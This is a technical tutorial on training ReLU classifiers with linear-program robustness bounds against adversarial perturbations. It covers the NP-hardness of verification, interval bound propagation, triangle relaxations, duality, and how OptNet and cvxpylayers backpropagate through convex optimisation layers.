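# Differentiating through convex optimisation layers to train networks with linear-program robustness bounds

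## What is a linear-program robustness bound, and how would one train on it?

A neural network that classifies images can give a different answer after someone alters the image by an amount too small to see, producing what researchers call an adversarial example. Running known attacks against a network may expose this weakness, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the network is robust, since a stronger one might succeed. Verification tries to prove that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the classification. One way to do this is to use the network's weights to construct a linear program (LP), which minimises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. The LP is constructed so that its optimal value is at most the network's true safety margin, so a positive value proves that the input is safe.

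The same bound can also serve in training. Certified training adjusts the weights to improve a guaranteed bound, which makes the trained network's robustness easier to prove. Nearly all certified training uses bounds that take far less computation than a linear program. But software such as OptNet and cvxpylayers can treat the solution of a convex optimisation problem as a network layer and backpropagate through it, so training on the LP bound is possible in principle. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much computation the gradients take and whether a tighter bound yields a better network.

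### The verification problem

A ReLU network alternates affine maps with the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Write $x'$ for the input, $z^{(k)}$ for the values entering the ReLUs of layer $k$ (the pre-activations) and $a^{(k)}$ for the values leaving them. With $a^{(0)} = x'$,

$$z^{(k)} = W^{(k)} a^{(k-1)} + b^{(k)}, \qquad a^{(k)} = \max(0, z^{(k)}), \qquad k = 1, \dots, K-1,$$

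$$f(x') = W^{(K)} a^{(K-1)} + b^{(K)}.$$

The output $f(x')$ holds one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

The usual attacker may shift every coordinate of a clean input $x$ by at most $\epsilon$. The allowed inputs form a box, $B(x) = \{x' : |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon \text{ for all } i\}$, which is the ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $x$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. For an image, all pixels may change at once, but none may change in brightness by more than $\epsilon$.

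Let $y$ be the correct class and $j$ a rival. The margin is the difference of their scores, $m_j(x') = f_y(x') - f_j(x')$, and the classification is correct while every margin is positive. Verification asks whether

$$m_j^* = \min_{x' \in B(x)} m_j(x')$$

is positive for every rival $j$.

A network small enough to solve by hand shows what is at stake. It has three inputs, two hidden neurons and two classes, so there is only one margin. The clean input is the origin and $\epsilon = 1$, which makes the box $[-1,1]^3$. The pre-activations and the margin are

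$$z_1 = 2x_1 + 2x_2 - x_3, \qquad z_2 = 2x_1 - x_2 + 2x_3, \qquad m = 9 - \text{ReLU}(z_1) - \text{ReLU}(z_2).$$

At the origin both ReLUs output zero and the margin is 9. The margin is smallest where the sum of the two ReLUs is largest. That sum is convex, so it reaches its maximum over the cube at one of the eight corners. At (1, 1, 1) both pre-activations equal 3 and the sum is 6; no other corner gives more than 5. The true minimum margin is therefore 3, so the network is robust on the whole cube.

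An attack might have missed that corner. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, repeatedly takes a step to lower the margin and moves the point back into the box whenever it leaves. Started at (0.5, 0.5, −0.5), where the second ReLU is off, it reaches (1, 1, −1) and stops there with a margin of 4, because every small move from that corner raises the margin. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) report a real example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They attacked a small convolutional network on a handwritten "eight" with 200 PGD steps and 10 random restarts, and the network still classified it as an "eight". Exhaustive search then found a perturbation of the same size that made the network classify it as a "two".

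### Why exact verification is NP-complete

Checking corners worked above only because the margin was concave in the input. In general a network's margin is neither concave nor convex, and no efficient method for finding its minimum is known. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) argues that the problem is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. The proof encodes a logical formula as a network. A clause such as "q1 or q2 or q3" becomes 1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)), which equals 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. The network's output is the sum over all clauses, and it can reach its target only if some assignment of true and false satisfies the entire formula. A fast method for finding inputs that reach a given output would therefore also solve such formulas quickly.

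Katz and colleagues reached the right conclusion, but Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found gaps in the proof. The component meant to force each input to be nearly 0 or nearly 1 also accepted everything in between. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, which is zero exactly when x is 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues had also used the violating input as the quick-to-check solution, without showing that such an input can be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the on/off pattern of the ReLUs. Once this pattern is fixed, every ReLU becomes a linear equation plus a linear inequality, leaving a linear program that can be solved in polynomial time. The difficulty lies entirely in the number of patterns, up to $2^n$ for $n$ ReLUs. If the identity is the only activation function,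 there are no patterns to choose and the whole problem reduces to one linear program, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) observes.

Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem stays NP-hard even with one hidden layer and a single output. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that for networks four neurons wide with a single input between 0 and 1, finding a violating input is NP-complete, and proving that none exists, as a robustness certificate does, is coNP-complete. Approximation is also hard, since it is NP-hard to distinguish a network whose minimum output is zero from one whose minimum grows in proportion to the number of clauses in the encoded formula. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that for narrow networks run repeatedly on their own output, estimating the worst-case output to within a fixed error below ¼ is NP-hard. So, unless P equals NP,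 any quickly computable bound must be badly loose on some networks.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that hard cases do not require exactly tuned weights. The paper adds Gaussian noise to every weight and bias of an adversarially chosen network. Even with one hidden layer and a fixed noise level of $2^{-11}$, no exact verifier can run in expected polynomial time on every such network, under the standard assumption that randomised algorithms cannot solve all NP problems efficiently. The theorem concerns worst-case starting networks, so it leaves open whether the networks that people actually train are hard to verify.

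In practice, the difficulty varies greatly with the radius. Katz and colleagues ran their solver on a 300-ReLU network for aircraft collision avoidance. For one input, proving robustness took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, at 0.1. Verifiers have improved greatly since, but Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, report that challenging cases still often can't be solved within a reasonable compute budget. Training visits every example many times, so it needs a method that takes far less computation than finding an exact answer.

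### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest bound in common use is interval bound propagation (IBP). It carries a lower and an upper limit for every neuron through the network, one layer at a time. If a layer's inputs lie within $r$ of a centre $\mu$, coordinate by coordinate, then its pre-activations have

$$\text{centre } W\mu + b, \qquad \text{radius } |W|\, r,$$

where $|W|$ is the matrix of absolute values. Subtracting and adding the radius gives the pre-activation bounds $l$ and $u$. ReLU never decreases, so its output lies between max(0, $l$) and max(0, $u$), and these limits feed the next layer. Gowal and colleagues put the cost at about two ordinary forward passes.

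In the example, both pre-activations have centre 0 and radius 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, so each lies in [−5, 5] and each ReLU output lies in [0, 5]. The margin is therefore at least 9 − 5 − 5 = −1. This bound is valid but does not certify robustness, because a margin of −1 would be a misclassification.

Gowal and colleagues avoid one source of looseness by merging the last layer into the margin before bounding it, as the example already does. If the correct class had score 9 + ReLU(z1) and its rival had score 2 ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2), the margin would be the same as before. But bounding the scores separately gives at least 9 for the correct class and at most 15 for the rival, hence a margin of at least −6. This bound is loose because the calculation sets ReLU(z1) to 0 in one score and to 5 in the other.

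The same kind of error remains inside the hidden layers. Here $z_1$ reaches 5 only at (1, 1, −1) and $z_2$ reaches 5 only at (1, −1, 1), yet the interval calculation combines the two maxima as if one input could produce both. Such errors compound over several layers. Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, compared bounds on a random network with four hidden layers of 100 neurons. One output had a true range of 1.81 to 1.85, but the layer-by-layer interval calculation gave a range of −11.68 to 13.47. That network was untrained, but Gowal and colleagues found that training on IBP bounds can produce weights for which those bounds are fairly tight.

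### The triangle relaxation and the full linear program

To do better one has to keep track of the fact that all neurons respond to the same input. Linear equations do this well, and the affine layers are linear already. Only the ReLUs stand in the way. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, replaced each of them with three linear inequalities. For a neuron with pre-activation bounds $l < 0 < u$,

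$$a \ge 0, \qquad a \ge z, \qquad a \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

In the plane of $z$ and $a$, these constraints form a triangle with corners at ($l$, 0), (0, 0) and ($u$, $u$). This is the smallest convex region that contains the graph of ReLU, which runs along the triangle's two lower sides. A neuron with $l < 0 < u$ is unstable, meaning that it may be on or off depending on the perturbation. A neuron is stable if $l \ge 0$, so that it is always on and $a = z$, or if $u \le 0$, so that it is always off and $a = 0$. Because these equalities are exact, stable neurons add no looseness of their own.

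Putting the pieces together gives the linear program for rival class $j$. The variables are all the $z$'s and $a$'s, including the perturbed input $a^{(0)}$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise} \quad & \big(W^{(K)}_{y} - W^{(K)}_{j}\big)\, a^{(K-1)} + b^{(K)}_y - b^{(K)}_j \\
\text{subject to} \quad & x_i - \epsilon \le a^{(0)}_i \le x_i + \epsilon, \\
& z^{(k)} = W^{(k)} a^{(k-1)} + b^{(k)}, \\
& a^{(k)}_i = z^{(k)}_i \quad \text{if } l^{(k)}_i \ge 0, \\
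& a^{(k)}_i = 0 \quad \text{if } u^{(k)}_i \le 0, \\
& a^{(k)}_i \ge 0, \;\; a^{(k)}_i \ge z^{(k)}_i, \;\; a^{(k)}_i \le \frac{u^{(k)}_i \big(z^{(k)}_i - l^{(k)}_i\big)}{u^{(k)}_i - l^{(k)}_i} \quad \text{otherwise.}
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $W^{(K)}_y$ is the row of the last weight matrix that produces the score for class $y$, and $k$ runs over the hidden layers. The optimal value is the LP bound. One solves such a program for each rival class.

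One must know $l$ and $u$ before writing down the program. Ehlers starts from interval arithmetic and then tightens the limits with further linear programs, which minimise and maximise each neuron's value in turn. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) describe the same recursion layer by layer in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, and note that a practical network may require millions of these sub-problems.

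The optimal value is a sound lower bound on the margin over all allowed inputs. Running the network on any allowed input gives values that satisfy every constraint of the program, because each point on the graph of ReLU lies in its triangle. The program therefore minimises the margin over a set that contains every real behaviour of the network, together with some points that no input produces. The minimum over this larger set can only be lower than or equal to the true minimum margin. The argument assumes only that $l$ and $u$ are valid.

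A positive LP bound for every rival class proves the input safe. A negative bound is inconclusive, because an adversarial example may exist or the enlarged set may merely include unsafe values that the real network never produces. In *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks*, Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2021) call this second possibility the fundamental drawback of the approach. A convex method could also, in principle, give a tighter bound than the LP. Salman and colleagues point out that the triangle is optimal for one neuron on its own, but the tightest convex set around the joint behaviour of all neurons would be smaller.

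In the example $l = -5$ and $u = 5$ for both neurons, so the sloping side of each triangle is $a \le (z + 5)/2$. The program minimises $9 - a_1 - a_2$, which pushes both outputs up to that side:

$$9 - \frac{z_1 + 5}{2} - \frac{z_2 + 5}{2} = 4 - \frac{z_1 + z_2}{2} = 4 - \frac{4x_1 + x_2 + x_3}{2}.$$

The last expression is smallest at $x$ = (1, 1, 1), where it equals 4 − 3 = 1. The LP bound is therefore +1, which certifies an input that the IBP bound of −1 could not.

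The LP improves on IBP because it bounds the sum $z_1 + z_2$ more tightly. If we treated the two pre-activations as independent, they could add up to 10 and the formula would return −1 again. Because they are functions of one shared input, they add up to at most 6. The LP bound is still below the true minimum of 3 because of the height of the triangles. At (1, 1, 1) each pre-activation is 3 and the real ReLU output is 3, but the relaxation permits 4. Splitting the problem by ReLU pattern removes this error. With both neurons on, the program becomes exact and returns 3, and the other three patterns give higher values. Anderson and colleagues prove that a suitable finite partition of the input set always brings the LP error to zero, though the number of parts can grow very large. Complete verifiers do something similar when they combine relaxations with branch and bound, dividing the problem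 only where the bound is too weak to settle it.

### Duality

Every linear program has a partner, its dual, which searches for the best proof of a lower bound. Write the program as: minimise $c^\top v$ subject to $Ev = d$ and $Gv \le h$. Give each equation a multiplier $\nu$ of either sign and each inequality a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, and require that $c + E^\top \nu + G^\top \lambda = 0$. Then for every feasible $v$,

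$$c^\top v = -\nu^\top E v - \lambda^\top G v \;\ge\; -\nu^\top d - \lambda^\top h.$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $v$, so any admissible multipliers give a lower bound on the optimal value. The dual program maximises this bound, and for a linear program with a finite optimum, the maximum equals the optimal value. The multipliers, also called dual variables, give the rate at which the optimal value changes as one shifts a constraint, when evaluated at the optimum.

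In the example, the optimal multiplier on each sloping side is 1. Adding the two inequalities gives $a_1 + a_2 \le (z_1 + z_2)/2 + 5 \le 8$, so the margin is at least 1, and anyone can check this without a solver. Poorer multipliers still give a valid bound. For example, since $a_i \ge 0$, we have $a_i \le 2a_i \le z_i + 5$, and adding these inequalities gives a margin of at least 9 − 16 = −7, which is valid but useless. Wong and Kolter use this freedom to choose multipliers in their training method, where they write down a feasible set of dual variables directly and never call a solver.

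### The robust loss

Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the scores only through the margins:

$$L = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{-m_j}\Big).$$

Training for robustness replaces the loss at the clean input with the largest loss anywhere in the box, and then looks for the weights $\theta$ that make the average of this worst case small. Finding the worst case exactly runs into the NP-hardness above, so every practical method substitutes an estimate. Adversarial training runs an attack such as PGD and uses the loss at the point it finds, which can never exceed the true worst case. Certified training puts a lower bound $\underline{m}_j$ in the place of each margin:

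$$L_{\text{rob}}(\theta) = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{-\underline{m}_j(x;\theta)}\Big).$$

Because the loss falls as any margin rises, $L_{\text{rob}}$ is at least as large as the true worst-case loss. Wong and Kolter prove this for any loss that is monotone in the scores and does not change when all scores shift by the same amount. With more than two classes, $L_{\text{rob}}$ could exceed the true worst-case loss even if the margins were exact, because the formula uses the worst perturbation for each rival class separately, and a single perturbation may not be the worst for all of them.

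For the worked example the estimates line up as follows.

| How one obtains the margin | Margin | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|
| Clean input | 9 | 0.0001 |
| PGD stopped at (1, 1, −1) | 4 | 0.018 |
| True minimum | 3 | 0.049 |
| LP bound | 1 | 0.313 |
| IBP bound | −1 | 1.313 |

The IBP loss is about 27 times the true worst-case loss on an input that is in fact safe, so minimising it would push the weights to change to fix a vulnerability that doesn't exist. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, link such over-regularisation to the poor standard accuracy of networks trained on imprecise bounds. Kaulen and colleagues report that the best current methods are all based on IBP, even though this reasoning suggests the LP bound should be a better training signal. These methods usually blend the IBP loss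 with an adversarial one, so that the training loss lies between an underestimate and an overestimate of the worst case. For example, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, combine an IBP term with a term that trains the network, on attacked inputs, to match the predictions of an adversarially trained teacher. The blended loss is not a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss, but it doesn't need to be, because a verifier is used to prove robustness after training.

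### Standard, adversarial and certified accuracy

Three figures describe how well such a network does on test data. Standard accuracy (or clean accuracy) is the share of unperturbed inputs that it classifies correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a particular attack. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier has proved that no allowed perturbation causes an error. The true robust accuracy lies between the certified and adversarial accuracies, but no known method computes it quickly.

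Wong and Kolter measured all three for networks trained in the ordinary way and for networks trained on their dual bound. The table lists accuracies in per cent, converted from their error rates. HAR is a data set of human activities recorded by smartphone sensors.

| Data set and radius | Training | Standard | Adversarial (PGD) | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | ordinary | 98.93 | 18.32 | 0 |
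| MNIST, 0.1 | certified | 98.20 | 95.89 | 94.18 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | ordinary | 90.64 | 18.15 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | certified | 78.27 | 68.37 | 65.47 |
| HAR, 0.05 | ordinary | 95.05 | 36.18 | 18.44 |
| HAR, 0.05 | certified | 92.20 | 78.48 | 78.10 |

Certified training closes most of the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy, but it lowers standard accuracy slightly on MNIST and substantially on Fashion-MNIST. For the ordinary MNIST network, PGD found no adversarial example for 18.32% of the test images and the bound certified none of them, so it is unknown whether the network is robust on those images.

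Certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier as well as the network. Gowal and colleagues gave an exact solver ten minutes per image, fell back on a linear program if it ran out of time, and counted the image as attackable if that failed too. Kaulen and colleagues describe complete verification as the normal way to measure certified accuracy today. So the bound used in training can be quite different from the one used in testing, and a method that trains on linear programs has to be tested with the same strong verifier as its rivals.

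### Differentiating the bound

Gradient descent on the robust loss needs its derivative with respect to the weights. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{rob}}}{\partial \theta} = -\sum_{j \ne y} p_j \, \frac{\partial \underline{m}_j}{\partial \theta}, \qquad p_j = \frac{e^{-\underline{m}_j}}{1 + \sum_{i \ne y} e^{-\underline{m}_i}}.$$

The factor $p_j$ is easy to compute from the bounds. In the example it is 0.27 for the LP bound and 0.73 for the looser IBP bound, so using the IBP bound gives this input nearly three times the weight in the update.

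The two methods differ in how one differentiates $\underline{m}_j$. An IBP bound consists of matrix products, absolute values and maxima, which standard deep-learning software differentiates automatically. An LP bound is computed by a solver. The last layer's weights appear in the linear program's objective, and the hidden layers' weights appear in its equations. The sloping side of every triangle also depends on the weights, since $l$ and $u$ depend on all the weights of the earlier layers. Training on the LP bound therefore requires a rule for how the optimal value changes when any of these coefficients changes.

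## How do OptNet and cvxpylayers pass gradients through a convex program?

Every layer of a network needs a forward rule, which computes its output, and a backward rule, which turns the derivative of the loss with respect to that output into derivatives with respect to the layer's inputs and weights. For an affine map, both rules are short formulas. An optimisation layer outputs the solution of an optimisation problem, and for most problems a solver must find that solution because no formula gives it.

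A few optimisation layers have formulas for their solutions. Amos (2019), in *Differentiable Optimization-Based Modeling for Machine Learning*, points out that ReLU is one of them, since max(0, x) is the number y ≥ 0 that minimises ½(x − y)². The linear program behind the LP bound has no such formula, so its backward rule must come from either the solver's steps or the conditions that define the solution.

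### Unrolling and implicit differentiation

Unrolling treats the solver as ordinary code, so automatic differentiation records each step and then applies the chain rule backwards through the record. For example, minimising $v^2 - pv$ gives $v = p/2$, whose derivative with respect to $p$ is ½. Gradient descent with step size ¼ repeats $v \leftarrow \tfrac12 v + \tfrac14 p$. Starting from $v = 0$, differentiating through these steps gives 0.4375 after three steps and 0.4995 after ten. These are derivatives of the last iterate, which approach ½ as the solver converges but don't reach it in any finite number of steps.

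Implicit differentiation ignores the steps. The solution satisfies $2v - p = 0$. If $p$ changes by $\delta p$, the equation must still hold, so $2\,\delta v - \delta p = 0$ and $\delta v = \tfrac12 \delta p$, which is exact. The general version is the implicit function theorem. Suppose the equations $F(v, \theta) = 0$ define the solution $v$ for given data $\theta$. Then

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial v}\,\delta v + \frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta}\,\delta\theta = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta v = -\Big(\frac{\partial F}{\partial v}\Big)^{-1} \frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta}\,\delta\theta,$$

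provided that the matrix $\partial F/\partial v$ is invertible.

Unrolling a few dozen steps of unconstrained gradient descent is easy. Amos notes that with constraints, each step usually includes a projection that may be hard to differentiate, and that storing all the iterates may become infeasible. *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers* (Agrawal, Amos and colleagues, 2019), which introduced cvxpylayers, adds that unrolling needs separate code for every algorithm, whereas the implicit formula works with any solver. But implicit differentiation requires an accurate solution and involves solving one more linear system. It fails where that system is singular, which causes much of the trouble with linear programs.

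### The OptNet backward pass

Amos and Kolter (2017), in *OptNet*, worked out the implicit formula for quadratic programs and built a layer around it. In the notation already used for linear programs, the layer solves

$$\text{minimise} \quad \tfrac12 v^\top Q v + c^\top v \qquad \text{subject to} \quad Ev = d, \quad Gv \le h,$$

where $v^\top Q v$ is never negative. Each of $Q, c, E, d, G, h$ may depend on earlier layers or be trainable. A linear program is the case $Q = 0$.

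With a multiplier $\nu_i$ for each equation and $\lambda_i \ge 0$ for each inequality, the KKT conditions include three sets of equations:

$$
\begin{aligned}
Qv + c + E^\top \nu + G^\top \lambda &= 0, \\
\lambda_i\,(Gv - h)_i &= 0 \quad \text{for every } i, \\
Ev - d &= 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

The top line requires the gradient of the objective and the multiplier-weighted gradients of the constraints to sum to zero. The middle line, complementary slackness, requires an inequality with slack to have a zero multiplier. The remaining conditions, $Gv \le h$ and $\lambda \ge 0$, are needed to identify the right solution, but small changes don't normally violate them, so they aren't used to compute the derivative.

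Now change the data slightly and require the three sets of equations to keep holding. Write $D(\cdot)$ for the diagonal matrix made from a vector. The product rule gives

$$
\underbrace{\begin{bmatrix} Q & G^\top & E^\top \\ D(\lambda)G & D(Gv-h) & 0 \\ E & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}}_{J}
\begin{bmatrix} \delta v \\ \delta\lambda \\ \delta\nu \end{bmatrix}
= -\begin{bmatrix} \delta Q\,v + \delta c + \delta G^\top \lambda + \delta E^\top \nu \\ D(\lambda)(\delta G\,v - \delta h) \\ \delta E\,v - \delta d \end{bmatrix}.
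$$

One could solve this system once for every entry of the data and assemble the full table of derivatives. That would be wasteful, because training needs only the effect on a single number, the loss $\ell$. The change in the loss is $(\partial\ell/\partial v)^\top \delta v$, so it suffices to solve one system with the transposed matrix:

$$
J^\top \begin{bmatrix} \bar v \\ \bar\lambda \\ \bar\nu \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} \partial\ell/\partial v \\ 0 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}.
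$$

This is the adjoint solve. Multiplying its answer by the right-hand side of the previous system, and reading off the coefficient of each change, gives every gradient at once:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial c} &= -\bar v, & \frac{\partial\ell}{\partial Q} &= -\tfrac12\big(\bar v v^\top + v \bar v^\top\big), \\
\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial d} &= \bar\nu, & \frac{\partial\ell}{\partial E} &= -\big(\nu \bar v^\top + \bar\nu v^\top\big), \\
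\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial h} &= D(\lambda)\bar\lambda, & \frac{\partial\ell}{\partial G} &= -\big(\lambda \bar v^\top + D(\lambda)\bar\lambda\, v^\top\big).
\end{aligned}
$$

Ordinary backpropagation has the same structure. *Learning to Optimize by Differentiable Programming* (Tao, Tong and Tan, 2026) derives backpropagation by treating the definition of each intermediate value in a program as an equality constraint. The multipliers then satisfy a triangular linear system, and solving it from the last row to the first is the usual backward pass. An optimisation layer differs only in that its system is not triangular, so it needs a general linear solve.

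A two-variable problem illustrates the formulas. Minimise $\tfrac12(v_1^2 + v_2^2) - 3v_1 - v_2$ subject to $v_1 \le 1$. Without the constraint the solution would be (3, 1); with it the solution is (1, 1) and the multiplier is 2. Let the loss be $v_1 + v_2$. The adjoint system is $\bar v_1 + 2\bar\lambda = 1$, $\bar v_2 = 1$ and $\bar v_1 = 0$, so $\bar\lambda = \tfrac12$. The gradient with respect to $h$ is 2 × ½ = 1, as expected, because raising the limit on $v_1$ raises $v_1$ by the same amount. The gradient with respect to $c$ is (0, −1). Its first entry is zero because changing $c_1$ does not affect the solution while the constraint is active. The gradient with respect to the row $G = (1, 0)$ is (−1, −3), and solving the problem again with the constraint $v_1 + t v_2 \le 1$ for a small $t$ confirms the −3.

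The formula for $\partial\ell/\partial G$ in *OptNet* has a misprint, an extra factor $D(\lambda)$ on the term $\lambda \bar v^\top$, which would give −5 instead of −3 in this example. The survey *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers in Neural Architectures* (Katyal, 2024) prints the formula correctly.

### qpth and the nearly free backward pass

Training on a batch of 128 images requires solving at least 128 programs at every step. In 2017 the leading commercial solvers, Gurobi and CPLEX, couldn't solve a batch of programs in parallel on a GPU. Amos and Kolter therefore wrote qpth, a solver for the PyTorch deep-learning library that solves the whole batch at once.

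qpth uses a primal-dual interior-point method. It introduces the slacks $s = h - Gv$ and keeps every $s_i$ and $\lambda_i$ positive, while driving the products $s_i\lambda_i$ towards zero. Each iteration linearises the KKT conditions at the current point and solves for a step. But linearising the KKT conditions is also how one obtains the matrix $J$, so the matrix in the solver's last iteration is, up to scaling and the solver's tolerance, the one that the adjoint solve needs. Dividing the complementary-slackness rows by $s$ makes the solver's matrix symmetric, which removes the difference between the matrix and its transpose.

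The backward pass saves time by reusing the matrix factorisation from the forward pass. Factorising a dense matrix takes time that grows with the cube of its size, while solving for one right-hand side with the existing factors takes time that grows only with the square. The solver also eliminates variables, so each iteration factorises only a matrix with one row per inequality.

Amos and Kolter timed qpth on random quadratic programs with 100 variables and 100 inequalities. A batch of 128 took 0.18 seconds on a Titan X GPU, compared with 4.7 seconds for Gurobi on a quad-core processor. This is a speedup of about 26 times, although they give a figure of over 100 in the paper's introduction. In a separate test, an OptNet layer was much slower than an ordinary linear layer of the same width. Because computation grows cubically with problem size, they found about 1,000 dimensions to be the practical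 limit. An LP bound for one MNIST digit has 784 input variables in addition to those for the neurons, so only very small networks would fit within this limit. qpth also used dense matrices throughout, so it could not exploit the many zeros in a verification LP, where each constraint involves only neighbouring layers.

The paper's other experiments show that exact gradients don't guarantee easy training. On 4×4 Sudoku, a network with an OptNet layer learned most of the constraints within three epochs from 9,000 training puzzles, without being given the rules, while a ten-layer convolutional network overfitted. On a signal-denoising task, however, an OptNet layer that started from random constraints reached a test error of 53.3, compared with 29.8 for a fully connected network and 16.5 for the standard hand-designed convex program. The layer did better than both, with an error of 14.4, only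 when Amos and Kolter started it from the hand-designed program. One possible difficulty they mention is that many changes to the parameters, such as rescaling a constraint and its limit together, leave the solution unchanged.

### How cvxpylayers turns a written problem into a layer

Users of qpth must first rewrite their problem as a quadratic program in standard form. cvxpylayers automates that work. It builds on CVXPY, a Python modelling language in which users write convex problems much as they would on paper, and turns those problems into PyTorch or TensorFlow layers.

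CVXPY accepts a problem only if it can verify convexity from how the user built each expression. cvxpylayers needs a stricter grammar, which Agrawal, Amos and colleagues call disciplined parametrised programming (DPP). When DPP checks whether an expression is affine, it treats parameters, the quantities that will receive gradients, as variables. It allows a product if one factor is affine in the parameters and contains no variables, and the other contains no parameters. DPP therefore allows a parameter matrix times a variable vector, but not a parameter times another parameter.

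The LP bound fits this grammar after a small change. The terms $W^{(k)} a^{(k-1)}$ are parameters times variables, which the grammar allows. The sloping side of the triangle, $a \le u(z - l)/(u - l)$, violates it if $l$ and $u$ are parameters, because it multiplies and divides them. We can avoid this by computing the slope $\sigma = u/(u - l)$ and the intercept $\tau = -\sigma l$ outside the layer and passing those in as the parameters, so the constraint becomes $a \le \sigma z + \tau$. PyTorch then backpropagates the gradients from $\sigma$ and $\tau$ through $l$ and $u$ to the weights.

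DPP guarantees that the whole layer splits into three stages, an arrangement known as affine-solver-affine form:

1. An affine map turns the parameters into the data of a standard-form program.
2. A solver returns the solution of that program.
3. A second affine map extracts the solution of the problem the user wrote.

The backward pass runs through the stages in reverse. CVXPY analyses the problem once and stores the map from parameters to data as a sparse matrix. Computing the data for new parameter values then takes one sparse multiplication, and backpropagating through this stage takes a multiplication by the transpose. In 2019 this cut the average time to prepare a logistic-regression problem from 18.9 to 1.49 milliseconds, and a control problem from 12.5 to 1.39 milliseconds.

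### Differentiating a cone program

The standard form in the solver stage is a cone program:

$$\text{minimise} \quad c^\top v \qquad \text{subject to} \quad Av + s = b, \quad s \in \mathcal{K}.$$

A cone is a set that contains every non-negative multiple of each of its points, and the cone $\mathcal{K}$ determines the type of problem. For a linear program, $A$ is $E$ stacked on $G$, and $b$ is $d$ stacked on $h$. The slack $s$ must be zero in the equality rows and non-negative in the inequality rows. Other cones give second-order cone programs and semidefinite programs, and every convex problem has a cone-program form.

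*Differentiating Through a Cone Program* (Agrawal, Barratt and colleagues, 2019) supplied the derivative that cvxpylayers uses. It starts from the homogeneous self-dual embedding, which combines a program and its dual into one system of equations. *Conic Optimization via Operator Splitting and Homogeneous Self-Dual Embedding* (2013) explains why solvers use this embedding. If the program is infeasible, the KKT conditions have no solution, but the embedding can yield a proof of infeasibility. A verification LP is always feasible, so here the embedding matters only because it leads to a convenient derivative.

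Let $\eta$ stack the multipliers $\nu$ and $\lambda$, and combine the unknowns into one vector $\omega = (v,\ \eta - s,\ 1)$. In a linear program each inequality has either a positive multiplier or a positive slack, or neither, but never both. A single number $\eta_i - s_i$ therefore records both: its positive part is the multiplier and its negative part is the slack. Let $\Pi$ be the map that recovers $(v, \eta, 1)$ from $\omega$. On the inequality rows it is simply a ReLU. Define

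$$
H = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & A^\top & c \\ -A & 0 & b \\ -c^\top & -b^\top & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad
N(\omega) = H\,\Pi(\omega) - \Pi(\omega) + \omega = \begin{bmatrix} A^\top \eta + c \\ b - Av - s \\ -c^\top v - b^\top \eta \end{bmatrix}.
$$

Setting $N(\omega)$ to zero makes the multipliers feasible, makes the constraints hold and makes the objective equal the dual bound, so it is the optimality condition in a single equation. Implicit differentiation then gives

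$$M\,\delta\omega = -\,\delta H\;\Pi(\omega), \qquad M = (H - I)\,\mathrm{D}\Pi(\omega) + I,$$

where $\mathrm{D}\Pi$ is the derivative of $\Pi$. For a linear program it is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros that marks which inequalities have positive multipliers. The adjoint solve finds a vector $g = (g_1, g_2, g_3)$ with

$$M^\top g = -\Big(\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial v},\; 0,\; -v^\top \frac{\partial\ell}{\partial v}\Big),$$

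and the gradients with respect to the data are

$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial A} = \eta\, g_1^\top - g_2\, v^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial\ell}{\partial b} = g_2 - g_3\,\eta, \qquad \frac{\partial\ell}{\partial c} = g_1 - g_3\, v.$$

Anyone who implements this should take the signs from *Differentiating Through a Cone Program*, because the appendix of the cvxpylayers paper has them reversed.

The derivation assumes that $M$ is invertible, but it never is. Multiplying $\omega$ by a positive number gives another solution of the embedding, so $M\omega = 0$. The right-hand side of the adjoint system is orthogonal to $\omega$, so if $M$ has no other null direction, the system still has a solution, and all its solutions give the same gradients. For example, when minimising $-v$ subject to $v \le 1$, $g = (0, 1, 0)$ solves the system. The resulting gradients of $v$ are −1 for $A$, 1 for $b$ and 0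 for $c$, which match the derivatives of $v = b/A$.

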